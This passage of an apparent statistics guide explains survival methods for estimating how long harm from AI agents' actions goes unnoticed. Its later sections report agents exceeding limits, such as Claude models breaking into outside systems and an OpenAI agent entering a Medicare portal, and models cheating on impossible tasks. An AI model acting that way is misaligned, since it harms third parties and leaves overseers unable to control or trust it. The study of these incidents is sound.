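This calculation requires two "dismissible component conditions". Among open changes with the same recorded characteristics, the rollback setting must not affect the hazard of discovery, and confirmation must not affect the hazard of rollback. An unrecorded characteristic that affects both discovery and rollback, such as the size of a change, breaks both conditions. Fast rollback could then remove the most noticeable changes first and lower the discovery hazard among the changes that remain open.

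Stensrud and colleagues applied the method to the same prostate cancer trial. They imagined a drug that acts on prostate cancer as estrogen does but has no effect on deaths from other causes. Using one of their methods, they estimated that the probability of death from prostate cancer within three years was 17% with estrogen, 18% with the imagined drug and 23% with a placebo. They concluded that most of estrogen's benefit did not come from a rise in deaths from other causes.

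Young and colleagues had thought that deaths from other causes might explain the benefit. Some of the same researchers worked on both papers, but the two analyses used different periods and measured different effects, and each is uncertain enough to allow either conclusion.

Researchers could check separable effects by assigning the two components at random in a trial with four groups. In medicine this requires a drug that contains only one component, which may not exist. But the supplier only has to change two settings, so it could run all four combinations and estimate the effects without relying on the dismissible component conditions. If discoveries are rare, each group would need to be large.

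Even in a trial with four groups, a setting may work in more than one way. Stensrud, Hernán and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings*, discuss a blood pressure treatment whose effect on kidney injury they want to separate from its effect on death. One component acts on receptors in the kidneys. The other lowers blood pressure, which can affect both survival and the kidneys. The first component's effect on kidney injury is still direct, but the second's combines direct and indirect effects. Stensrud and colleagues call this situation "partial isolation".

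Fast rollback could work like the blood pressure component. If each restoration sends clerks a message, they may check neighbouring accounts and discover harm from changes that are still open. The trial would correctly measure the fast-rollback setting's effect on the number of discoveries, but the supplier could not attribute all of that effect to lost evidence. To separate out the effect of the messages, the supplier could add a fifth group with fast rollbacks and no messages.

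## What have competing-risks studies of AI agents found?

Researchers began to apply competing-risks methods to AI agents in 2026. The data so far come mainly from software projects, which keep a dated record of every change to their code. Nobody has yet measured how long it takes to discover harm from an agent's action, so an operator can use these studies' methods more safely than their estimates.

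### Corrections to merged code

The fullest study, Xia and Miller's *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, compares agents' and people's code in 182 open-source projects. Each project's repository records every saved change, or commit, with its date and author. The study follows each line of code from time zero, when its commit is merged into the project's software. Follow-up ends when a later commit changes or deletes the line, or on 31 May 2026, when the study closed. The oldest lines date from 1 May 2025, so none had more than 13 months of follow-up.

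Xia and Miller started from 2,860 GitHub projects and kept those where agents had contributed steadily for at least three months. They identified agents' commits by the names and signatures that tools such as Claude Code leave. If a developer pasted in an agent's code without a signature, it counted as human-written, which probably makes agent and human code look more alike than they are.

A line can have only one first change, so the possible reasons for that change compete. The study sorts commits into 13 purposes based on file types and the wording of the commit message, and uses a language model for unclear cases. Bug fixes, security fixes and reverts (commits that undo an earlier one) count as corrections. All other purposes, such as new features, tidying and updates to outside software, count as competing events.

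| Agents' lines compared with people's | Cause-specific hazard ratio (95% interval) | Fine–Gray ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Any correction | 1.49 (1.05–2.12) | 1.46 (1.02–2.08) |
| Bug fix | 1.51 (1.06–2.16) | 1.45 (1.02–2.07) |
| Security fix | 1.20 (0.82–1.75) | 1.18 (0.81–1.72) |
| Revert | 1.42 (0.57–3.54) | 1.39 (0.55–3.49) |

For changes of all kinds, the hazard ratio was 1.11 (0.85 to 1.45), so it is unclear whether developers rework agents' lines sooner or later than people's. But among lines not yet changed, bug fixes changed agents' lines at about one and a half times the rate of people's. By 180 days after the merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

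The cause-specific ratio shows that this gap does not arise merely because agents' lines escape other rewrites and so stay in place longer.

The raw shares give a different impression, with 75.8% of agents' lines and 65.6% of people's unchanged when the study closed. But agents' lines were newer on average, so they had less time to change, and the raw shares combine projects where code changes often with projects where it rarely does. The regressions account for differences in follow-up time and compare lines only within the same project.

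The evidence for more corrections is fairly weak, since the lower limits of both intervals are only just above 1. Xia and Miller also calculated 18 Fine–Gray ratios, and about one in 20 such intervals would exclude 1 by chance even if there were no real difference. However, corrections were one of the study's main questions, so this result was not picked from a long list because it stood out.

Projects differed enormously in how soon developers and agents reworked agents' lines relative to people's. Agents' lines were reworked relatively sooner in projects where people merged more proposed changes without review, with the hazard ratio rising by about 6% for each 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges. This doesn't show that review prevents harmful changes, because the ratio covers changes made for any reason. Nobody assigned review at random, so projects that skip it may also differ in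 many other ways. The six project characteristics in the analysis together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

### How far a bug fix stands for discovered harm

A bug fix shows that someone thought the code was faulty. It counts as a discovery in the sense used so far only if the fault also did harm and someone recognised that a particular action caused it. Many bugs do no harm because a test catches them before they affect any user. Agents wrote or co-wrote close to half of the bug fixes to agents' own lines, so in some cases perhaps no person noticed the fault.

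The date of a repair commit can also be later than the date of discovery. If a user reports a fault in March and a developer repairs it in May, treating the commit as the discovery makes the estimated delay two months too long. Treating a rollback as the discovery can cause the same error.

The changed lines also do not match the faulty ones. A developer who repairs one line often rewrites its neighbours, and the study then counts several corrections for one mistake. Other repairs only add missing code, such as a check that a payment is positive, and the study counts no correction because no existing line changes. The 4.0% could therefore be higher or lower than the share of agents' lines in which somebody found a fault. Xia and Miller acknowledge that a changed line need not have been defective, which is why they analyse each purpose separately.

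When someone rewrites a line of code for a reason other than fixing a bug, the records don't show whether the line was faulty. A developer who replaces a function to add a feature may delete good code, or a bug that has been corrupting customers' data for months without anyone noticing. Both deletions appear in the data as competing events. Assuming that the rewritten lines were harmless would repeat the mistake of assuming that a rolled-back change was harmless.

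Unlike the supplier's customer table, a code repository keeps every old version, so somebody who found the corrupted data a month later could still trace it to the deleted function. Under the coding recommended earlier for overwritten actions, follow-up should therefore continue after the rewrite. The study stops following each line at its first change. That suits measuring maintenance work, but as an estimate of harm, the 4.0% covers only lines whose first change was a bug fix.

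Even a cosmetic edit can end follow-up this way. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, describe a commit that restyled 128 lines written by Devin, which its maker presents as an autonomous software engineer. None of those lines had been changed before, and 111 of the 128 edits altered only names, values or formatting. The researchers followed 8,317 lines past edits like these, until a commit changed the structure of the code or the study ended. Doing so hardly changed their estimates across projects, but the check takes little work and an operator could copy it. For example, if somebody corrects the spelling of a customer's name, the supplier should keep looking for harm from the merge.

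The extra corrections could mean that agents make more mistakes or only that people find them sooner. Xia and Miller provide some separate evidence from automatic scanners, which they ran on each commit's files before and after the change. Per line of source code changed, agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings as people's (1.08 to 1.21), and 1.51 times as many severe ones (1.33 to 1.70). As in the equal audit of two safeguards described earlier, how much attention the work received later doesn't affect these counts. Scanners find only the weaknesses they have rules for, raise false alarms and cannot show that anyone was harmed. Still, the result makes it more likely that at least some of the extra corrections reflect extra faults.

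### Many lines, few projects

One commit can change thousands of lines, so these studies have the same problem as the supplier's batches of merged accounts. For example, suppose the supplier's agent makes 1,000 changes in ten batches of 100, using a different rule for each batch. Two of the rules are faulty, and clerks discover harm from all 200 changes made under them and from none of the rest, so 20% of the changes have a discovery.

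The usual standard error treats the changes as independent. Let eᵢ be the difference between change i's outcome and the average, which is 0.8 for a change with a discovery and −0.2 for one without. With n changes, the variance of the share is

Σ eᵢ² / n² = (200 × 0.64 + 800 × 0.04) / 1,000² = 0.00016,

which gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. A clustered standard error first adds up the differences within each batch, and only then squares them:

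Σ (batch total)² / n² = (2 × 80² + 8 × 20²) / 1,000² = 0.016.

The standard error is now 12.6 points, ten times as large, because the supplier has in effect tested ten rules, not 1,000 changes. If changes in the same batch had nothing in common, positive and negative differences would mostly cancel within each batch, and the two formulas would give similar answers. The method is the same in a Cox regression, except that each line's influence on the estimated coefficient replaces eᵢ.

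Clustered standard errors can be unreliable when there are few clusters. A common alternative is the cluster bootstrap. The analyst draws ten batches at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, keeps every change in each batch drawn, and recalculates the share. After several hundred repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the supplier, the interval runs from about 0% to 50%, compared with 17.5% to 22.5% when changes are treated as independent.

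Rahman and colleagues measured how much clustering by repository affects estimates of how long agents' code lasts. They followed 644,177 lines of code, merged into 215 projects before August 2025, until the end of that year. They counted any change to a line as the event, whatever the reason. The hazard ratio for Devin's lines compared with people's was 0.90. Treating lines as independent gave a 95% interval of 0.88 to 0.91, apparently strong evidence that Devin's code lasts longer. Clustering errors by repository widened the interval to 0.43 to 1.89, about as wide as one from 300 independent lines would be.

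They then repeated the comparison under 88 combinations of reasonable choices, such as how to track a line, whether to count lines or whole blocks, and which edits count as changes. Twenty-two of the resulting comparisons are between Devin's code and people's code across all projects.

| How the 22 analyses treat uncertainty | Devin's code changed sooner | No clear difference | Devin's code changed later |
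|---|---|---|---|
| Every line or block independent | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| Clustered by proposed change | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| Clustered by repository | 3 | 18 | 1 |

To test whether three results out of 22 could be due to chance, the team shuffled the labels "Devin" and "human" among the proposed changes 500 times and repeated all the analyses each time. About a third of the shuffles gave at least three results in that direction, so the three results are not evidence of a difference. Comparisons within the same project showed no difference in any analysis. But only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and human code, so the main comparison could reliably detect only a hazard ratio below 0.32 or above 3.13, and could have missed a difference even if Devin's code was changing at twice the rate of human code.

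The result was more consistent for agents that developers supervise more closely, mostly GitHub's Copilot. People's code changed sooner than these agents' code in 24 of 44 analyses with standard errors clustered by repository, and the opposite was true in one. Shuffling the labels seldom produced as many results in which people's code changed sooner.

Clustering widens the interval but does not stop a large batch from dominating the estimate. One proposed change contained 41.7% of Devin's lines, and developers had changed only 4.8% of the lines in it by the end of the year. Without it, the hazard ratio rises from 0.90 to 1.42. For this reason, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) give every proposed change equal weight in *Will It Survive?*, an earlier study of the same projects. They found a hazard ratio of 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93) for all agents together, and no significant difference when every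 line counted equally. Operators should weight records equally to estimate how many are damaged, and batches equally to estimate how often the agent makes a mistake.

None of this directly undermines the finding about corrections, because Xia and Miller had already clustered their errors by repository, and the analyses of Devin count all changes, not only corrections. The labels pose a more serious challenge to the finding.

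### When causes are mislabelled

Rahman and colleagues ran Xia and Miller's design on their own data. For changes of any kind, agents' lines had a hazard ratio of 0.92 (p = 0.68), which agrees with the original finding of no clear difference. For corrections, the cause-specific hazard ratio depended on how the commits were labelled. It was 0.68 when keyword rules took priority, so agents' code appeared to need fewer corrections. It was 1.37 when language models labelled the same commits, close to the original 1.49. Neither new ratio differed significantly from 1 (p = 0.22 and 0.14).

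Labels matter this much because corrections are rarer than other changes, so mislabelling even a small share of the other changes can produce more false corrections than real ones. Suppose developers correct 30 of 1,000 lines written by agents and rewrite another 200 for other reasons. Of 1,000 lines written by people, they correct 20 and rewrite another 300 for other reasons. In both groups, a classifier recognises 80% of the corrections and wrongly labels 10% of the other rewrites as corrections.

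| | Agents' lines | People's lines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True corrections | 30 | 20 | 1.50 |
| Corrections recognised | 24 | 16 | |
| Other rewrites labelled as corrections | 20 | 30 | |
| All labelled corrections | 44 | 46 | 0.96 |

A 50% excess has vanished, although the classifier favours neither group. People's lines simply had more rewrites to mislabel.

If the analyst knows the error rates, the true number can be recovered. Let m be the number of labelled corrections and n the number of changes of all kinds. If s is the share of real corrections that the classifier recognises and f the share of other changes that it mislabels, the true number of corrections is

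(m − f × n) / (s − f).

The corrected count is (44 − 0.1 × 230) / 0.7 = 30 for agents' lines and (46 − 0.1 × 320) / 0.7 = 20 for people's. The error rates have to be estimated from a sample of cases that people have labelled carefully, and any uncertainty in them makes the corrected counts uncertain too.

Rahman's team used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to compare their classifiers' labels with a researcher's hand labels on 618 commits. The keyword rules scored 0.38. Three language models and their combined votes scored 0.69 to 0.72, about the same as the agreement between two people (0.68). The rules tended to label too many commits as corrections. For example, they counted the restyling of Devin's 128 lines as a correction because the commit message began with "fix", but two of the three models labelled it an improvement.

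The team then adjusted the language models' labels for their errors, much as in the formula above. In one version of the adjustment, based on the models' majority vote, corrections made up 24.8% of the commits that reworked supervised agents' code, 26.1% for Devin's and 23.1% for people's. The intervals overlap widely. These are shares of the reworking commits, so they do not measure how likely a line is to need correction. Two groups can have the same share even if developers rework one group's code twice as often.

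The original study's classifier used rules first and a language model for the difficult cases, and it agreed with one author's labels on 100 commits at a kappa of 0.94. That is much better than the other team's keyword rules, and better than two people managed with each other, though the categories differ. But 100 commits probably include only a few dozen corrections, too few to measure the error rates precisely. Xia and Miller have published their data, so somebody could test the result directly by labelling their commits again with a different classifier. Until then, the excess of corrections is a plausible result that one team has found and another could neither confirm nor reject. The second team's data also end in 2025 and cover older versions of the agents.

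An operator who classifies the reasons for rollbacks will have the same difficulty. If the supplier's software searches the IT department's notes for words such as "error" or "wrong", it will count many failed upgrades as discoveries of harm. Clerks should read a random sample of the notes, including some that the software labelled as harmless, as well as the disputed cases. When all three language models agreed, their label matched the researcher's for 86% of commits, but when only two agreed, the majority label matched for 54%.

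### Endings that compete while an agent is working

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) applies competing risks to an earlier stage, when the agent is still carrying out its task. The agent makes up to a fixed number of attempts. The run ends at the first attempt in which the agent completes the task as authorised, stops safely by giving up or asking a person for help, or produces an effect outside the scope its operator permits. If none of these happens by the last attempt, the run is censored.

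Let eₜ be the chance that a run still going at attempt t leaves the permitted scope at that attempt. The Aalen–Johansen sum, with attempts in place of days, gives the probability that the agent leaves the scope within K attempts. If eₜ is always e, and the chance that a run ends in any of the three ways is h at every attempt, the sum becomes (e/h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K).

In an invented case, an agent has a 1% chance of leaving its scope at each attempt and a limit of 20 attempts.

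| | Task can be completed | Task is impossible | Task is impossible and the agent never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes, per attempt | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Stops safely, per attempt | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Leaves its scope, per attempt | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Has left its scope by attempt 20 | 8.8% | 12.8% | 18.2% |
| Still running after attempt 20 | 12.2% | 35.8% | 81.8% |

The agent's chance of leaving its scope at each attempt is the same in all three columns, but the total risk doubles in the last column because nothing else ends the run. With no limit on attempts, that agent would be certain to leave its scope eventually.

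A safe stop ends the run before the unwanted effect occurs, so a lower cumulative incidence means that fewer runs go wrong. The same inference doesn't hold for a rollback that only removes the traces of harm.

Bouke also splits the hazard into two factors, eₜ = aₜ × bₜ, where aₜ is the chance that the agent tries something outside its scope and bₜ is the chance that the attempt takes effect because nothing blocks it. In one study that Bouke cites, a model tried prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. Better training might lower the first figure, and stricter permissions might lower the second. The two factors can also depend on what has already happened, since an agent that keeps running into blocks may behave differently afterwards.

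In a published experiment, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of impossible programming tasks, compared with 9% when researchers let it flag a task for a person's attention. Stopping safely more often would produce such a fall, but the option may also have made GPT-5 less inclined to cheat at each attempt. A competing-risks model could help to separate these two effects, which can't be done from the published totals alone.

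Bouke's clock counts the attempts before an effect, not the days until somebody discovers it. If the supplier's agent had no permission to merge accounts, this clock would stop at the attempt that merged them on 3 March, which is when the clock for discovery starts. The figures in the table therefore don't measure how long a harm stays hidden. They aren't estimates of harm either, since an agent can overstep its permissions without hurting anyone, and the merge could have done the same damage even if the agent had full permission.

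The model has not yet produced estimates from real agents because the data are missing. Bouke audited 102 agent evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026 and found none whose released data included everything the estimator requires.

| What the evaluation does | Evaluations out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Records effects outside the scope or violations of the task's rules | 87 |
| Records safe stopping as a full outcome of its own | 26 |
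| Does both, with stopping as a full outcome | 20 |
| Distinguishes blocked attempts from successful ones, at least partly | 23 |
| Releases step-by-step records, at least partly | 26 |
| Fails to separate reaching the limit from failing the task | 79 |

The last row shows a familiar mistake in a new setting, which is counting a run that reaches the limit as a failure when it is censored. The data set closest to complete came from a study of reasoning effort with 840 runs, which recorded limits and blocked attempts but not safe stopping.

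Some of these counts are uncertain. A second reading of 30 evaluations agreed with the first in only 63% of cases on whether and how the evaluations recorded stopping. A third reading then settled the answers for 50 evaluations. Even with every doubtful answer resolved in the evaluations' favour, none of the evaluations with step-by-step records met all the conditions. The audit also measures evaluations against the requirements of Bouke's own model, and many were designed for other purposes.

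In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one at the end. The data cover 84,540 runs by older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and 14,025 of the runs ended early because the agent took the small reward. Nothing else could end a run before step 20, so the Kaplan–Meier curve gives the right probability of taking the small reward without adjustment for competing events. If the agents had also been able to ask a person for help, requests for help would have been a competing event.

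Bouke proposes a standard log with one row for each attempt and a field for what happened after an effect outside the scope, such as its detection or repair. If operators used that field to record the date of detection and the date they stopped looking, the log could supply data for a discovery curve.

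## Can the time to discovery be estimated from existing incident records?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an account of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. A misconfiguration had given the models internet access they were not supposed to have. One of the break-ins happened in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August. Averaging such delays would probably underestimate how long harm from agents stays hidden, because every published delay comes from a case that somebody found.

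### The dates that developers have published

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. After this disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July and found three incidents the next day, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

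The review missed some runs because the AI agent Anthropic used to search for relevant transcripts overlooked a set in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found this set, which contained the January incident, in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained administrator access to an outside system and read one person's personal information.

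Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

| Incident | Happened | Anthropic found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system | January 2026 | August | 182–242 days |
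| Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | April | 24 July | 85–114 days |
| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | April or later | 24 July | At most 114 days |
| Research model breaks into a company's application | April or later | 24 July | At most 114 days |

The delays are ranges because Anthropic gave only the month for some dates. The malicious package is another case where the repair date differs from the discovery date. PyPI, the public registry of Python software, automatically removed the package after about an hour. By then 15 systems had run it, and Anthropic did not learn what Claude had done until July.

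An incident in Australia has more exact dates. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the action |
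|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister makes the incident public | 24 September | 97 |

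Bouke, whose audit of incidents and evaluations appeared earlier, gives 18 June for the action, 11 August for detection and 24 September for disclosure. The first two dates are a day earlier than those in the table, probably because of the time difference with the United States. The disclosure date seems to be in Australian time, because the prime minister spoke in New York on 23 September. Mixing time zones adds a day to the total delay, which hardly matters over three months but would matter if the delay were only a few hours.

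OpenAI's account is consistent with these dates but less exact. Its post *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) puts the incident in June. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports, citing the same post, that the company first learned of the suspected breaches in mid-August and delayed telling the government while it investigated.

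The discovery time is therefore about 54 days. By then, someone at OpenAI had recognised what the agent had done, though the agency did not hear about it for another month. It is less clear whether the action belongs in a study of harm. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found that the portal's archived code directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may not have needed to hack anything.

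Bouke's audit lists the month each of 22 incidents happened and the month it was disclosed, except that three events are dated only to 2026. Among the other 19, the median time from event to disclosure is three months and the longest is 11. These figures include the time developers spent investigating and deciding what to publish, so they overstate the delay before discovery. That time usually can't be subtracted, because Bouke found no detection date for most of the incidents that happened in evaluations.

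Most of Bouke's months agree with developers' reports where the two can be compared. Anthropic confirms January for the Opus 4.6 incident and gives April as the earliest date for the first three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates a report by the UK AI Security Institute to 4 August, which matches Bouke's month.

The Hugging Face break-in is harder to date. Bouke lists it under May, while Smalley and Greig place it in July. OpenAI's technical report describes a related event on 8 May, which may explain the difference. The break-in was disclosed in July, so the delay is two months if it happened in May and less than a month if it happened in July.

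### Why these delays cannot go into a Kaplan–Meier curve

A Kaplan–Meier curve fitted to the 19 delays would reach 100% at 11 months, as if developers disclosed every incident within that time. All 19 cases have an event date and none is censored, so the estimate cannot account for incidents that remain unknown.

The calculation also needs the number of actions at risk on each day. Most of those actions are harmless and some have done harm that nobody has noticed, but a list of incidents omits both.

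Some lists leave out known cases too. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR chose 18 of these from its own evaluations as the most interesting of a larger number, which included more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. METR also warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

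The Australian case involved a similar choice. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one review of old training runs uncovered activity at four agencies. OpenAI told two of them on 10 September, another on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare only on 24 September. According to Smalley and Greig, the company had judged that the activity at the institute did not meet its criterion for disclosure. If disclosure depends on severity, public records describe delays for severe incidents better than for minor ones.

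Anthropic comes closest to providing a count of what was at risk. The three incidents in its first review involved six runs out of 141,006, or about 4 in 100,000. All four incidents involved seven runs, which is about 1.5 in 100 million when divided by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search. The second rate is much lower because most of those transcripts came from work in which such an incident was much less likely.

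These figures are the shares of runs in which reviewers found a serious incident, and they don't measure how long discovery took. To calculate a discovery curve, Anthropic would also need the date of every run and the last date on which someone would have recorded a discovery from it. It may well have both, but it has not published them.

### Seventy known cases out of 120

An invented example shows how large the error from using only known cases can be. A company's agents cause harm ten times a month for 12 months. Staff discover half of each month's cases after one month and the other half after nine, so the true average delay is five months. At the end of month 12, an analyst collects every case discovered so far.

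| | Delay of 1 month | Delay of 9 months | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful events in 12 months | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Known at the end of month 12 | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| Not yet known | 5 | 45 | 50 |

The 70 known cases have an average delay of (55 × 1 + 15 × 9) / 70, or 2.7 months, which is little more than half the true average. Statisticians call this selection right truncation. A case enters the data only if someone discovered it before the analyst collected the records. Unlike right-censored actions, the 50 unknown cases do not appear in the data at all.

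Truncation can also make monitoring seem to improve or worsen when it has not changed. If the known cases are grouped by month of harm, the average delay is five months for months 1 to 3 and one month for months 4 to 11, so monitoring seems to have improved greatly. If the same cases are grouped by month of discovery, the average is one month up to month 9 and five months from month 10, so monitoring seems to have become much worse.

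The error grows when agents do more work each month, because more of the harmful events are then recent, and recent events appear in the data only if they were discovered quickly. Suppose harmful events rise by 10 a month, from 10 in the first month to 120 in the twelfth. At the end of the year, 360 of the 780 events are known, with an average delay of only 1.7 months. Most incidents in Bouke's audit date from April to July 2026, so its delays are probably biased downward in the same way.

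### Working backwards from the longest delay

AIDS researchers had the same problem in the 1980s when they tried to estimate how long after HIV infection people developed AIDS. They often knew when people had been infected by a blood transfusion, but the case registers included only those who had already fallen ill. Someone infected in 1985 who was in the register by the middle of 1986 must have fallen ill unusually fast. In 1988, the statistician Stephen Lagakos and colleagues published an estimator for such data and applied it to 258 adults and 37 children.

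Their method reverses time. For each known case, the analyst calculates its window, the time between the harmful event and the closing date of the data. A case can appear only if its delay is no longer than its window. To estimate how common a delay of t is, the analyst therefore uses only cases with a window of at least t, since the others could not have shown such a delay. Let

r(t) = (cases with a delay of exactly t) / (cases with a delay of t or less and a window of at least t).

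This fraction estimates the probability that a delay is exactly t, given that it is no longer than t. Let F(t) be the probability of a delay of t or less, and let M be the longest window in the data. Starting from the longest delay and working down,

F(t) / F(M) = ∏ (1 − r(s)),

where the product runs over every observed delay s longer than t. It is a Kaplan–Meier calculation with the clock running backwards.

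In the invented case, only events from months 1 to 3 have a window of nine months or more. The data contain all 30 of these events, and 15 of them have a delay of nine months, so r(9) is 15/30, or 0.5. The estimated share with a shorter delay is therefore 1 − 0.5, or 50%. Those shorter delays are all one month, so the estimated average delay is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9, or five months, which is correct.

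The same result can be used to estimate how many cases remain undiscovered. Five cases are known from each of months 4 to 11. These months have windows shorter than nine months, so the five cases are only half of each month's harmful events, and the estimated total for each month is 5 / 0.5 = 10. That leaves five undiscovered cases in each of the eight months, or 40 in addition to the 70 known ones. The method gives no estimate for month 12 because it has a window of zero and no known cases.

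#### What the method cannot recover

The calculation gives F(t) only as a share of F(M), the probability of discovery within the longest window, which is 11 months in the invented case. If another ten harmful events a month stayed hidden forever, the analyst would have the same 70 cases and would still estimate that staff find half of all harm within a month, when the true share would be a quarter. The method also cannot show what share of the agents' actions did harm, because the data do not include the number of actions.

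The method assumes that the delays follow the same pattern throughout the period. Suppose the company improved its agents and its monitoring after month 3, so that only five harmful events occurred each month and staff found each one a month later. The known cases would be the same 70, but the 40 undiscovered cases from months 4 to 11 would not exist. The analyst can't tell from the dates alone whether many cases remain undiscovered or the company has solved the problem.

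Estimates of long delays also depend on a few old cases. The 50% estimate is based on the 30 events from the first three months, so its standard error is about 9 percentage points, even though the data contain 70 cases.

Bouke's incidents show that the result can depend heavily on a few cases. The audit's last search was in September 2026, so an incident from May has a window of four months. Applying the reverse-time method to the 19 dated incidents raises the median time to disclosure from three months to five. The calculation begins with the longest delay, 11 months, and only four incidents have a window that long. Two of those four are laboratory experiments whose effects never left the test environment. Leaving both out raises the median to eight months. An estimate this sensitive to two cases is not a useful guide to how quickly developers disclose incidents, and it is even less useful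 as a guide to how quickly they discover them.

### Harm that only audits uncover

Some harm is discovered only when somebody checks for it. The audit date is then the correct date of discovery, but it partly reflects the audit schedule. An operator deciding how often to audit would rather know when a check could first have found the harm. That time is known only to lie between the last check that found nothing and the check that found the harm. This is interval censoring, as in the earlier case where the records gave only the date of a rollback.

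Suppose the supplier's agent makes 1,000 changes and no customer complains about any of them. Auditors check half of the changes both 30 and 60 days after execution, and the other half only at 60 days.

| | Checked at 30 and 60 days | Checked at 60 days only |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 500 | 500 |
| Harm found at day 30 | 20 | No check |
| Harm found at day 60 | 10 | 30 |
| No harm found | 470 | 470 |

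Treating the audit dates as exact underestimates how often harm could be found by day 30. It gives 20 of the 1,000 changes, or 2%, but some of the 30 cases in the right-hand column would also have shown up at day 30 if anyone had looked.

Let F(t) now be the probability that a check at time t would find harm. A case with interval L to R then contributes F(R) − F(L) to the likelihood. Let p be the share of the 60 harmful changes that a check on day 30 would have exposed. This share includes all 20 cases found on day 30 and an estimated fraction p of the 30 cases that auditors checked only once. Therefore p = (20 + 30p) / 60, which gives p = 2/3. The estimate of F is 4% at day 30 and 6% at day 60. When many intervals overlap, a program repeats this splitting until the shares stop changing, using a method that the statistician Bruce Turnbull published in 1976.

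The data do not show how the curve rises between two checks, so an operator should not read a date such as day 45 from it. The method also assumes that auditors find all the harm present and don't schedule checks because they suspect something. If clerks check an account early because a payment looks odd, the check itself is evidence of harm.

The Australian documents give only an upper limit on the time to discovery. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, so discovery took at most 54 days. The lower limit depends on when the review began, which was some time after the Hugging Face break-in.

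### Logs that begin after the action

An operator may start tracking discoveries months after its agent began working. The operator can include earlier actions, but should add each one to the risk set only at the age it had reached when tracking began. Statisticians call this delayed entry, or left truncation.

Suppose the supplier starts tracking its agent's changes on 1 May. The agent makes 100 changes that day and had made another 100 changes 30 days earlier. Staff had already discovered harm from ten of the older changes, but nobody kept a record of those discoveries. The supplier tracks the remaining 90 along with the 100 new changes.

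| | Made on 1 May | Made 30 days earlier | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk, days 1–30 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Recorded discoveries, days 1–30 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| At risk, days 31–60 | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Recorded discoveries, days 31–60 | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The hazard is 10/100 in the first month and 18/180 in the second, so the probability of discovery within 60 days is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If the analyst counts the 90 older changes as at risk since they were executed, the first-month hazard falls to 10/190 and the estimate to 14.7%. This is the immortal time bias described earlier, because the supplier added the older changes only if they had gone their first month without a discovery.

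Delayed entry also applies to rollbacks. If the IT department had rolled back some older changes before 1 May, those would be missing too, and the same risk sets would give the correct hazard of rollback. The method assumes that older changes still in place on 1 May are as likely to be discovered later as newer changes that reach the same age. This assumption would be doubtful if the supplier had replaced the agent's model in April.

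If tracking always begins a week after execution, the supplier cannot estimate how many discoveries occur in the first week. It can only estimate how many of the changes that reach the end of that week without a discovery will have one later.

### Scans that find actions of many ages at once

Anthropic found three of its incidents on 24 July, when the Opus 4.7 attack was about three months old. That age is little evidence of how easily someone could have noticed the attack, because it depends mainly on when Anthropic decided to look. Anthropic looked because OpenAI had made an announcement three days earlier. If OpenAI had waited until 21 August, the delays would probably have been a month longer.

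Suppose an agent does harm on the first day of each month from January to June, and nobody notices until a scan on 1 July finds all six cases, with delays of one to six months. A Kaplan–Meier curve of these delays falls by a sixth each month, as if people discovered half of all harm within three months. Only the January case has a window of six months, and its delay is also six months, so r(6) is 1/1 and the reverse-time method estimates that every delay lasts six months. Neither result reflects the fact that a single scan found all six cases at once.

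Bouke's data have a similar pattern. Developers disclosed eight of the 19 dated incidents in September 2026, the last month the audit covers, and these had happened between October 2025 and July 2026. Much of this disclosure probably came from companies reviewing old records after the Hugging Face incident. The reverse-time method assumes that the chance of disclosure depends on an incident's age, which such reviews would violate. The medians of five and eight months are therefore doubtful, as they also are because of the small numbers.

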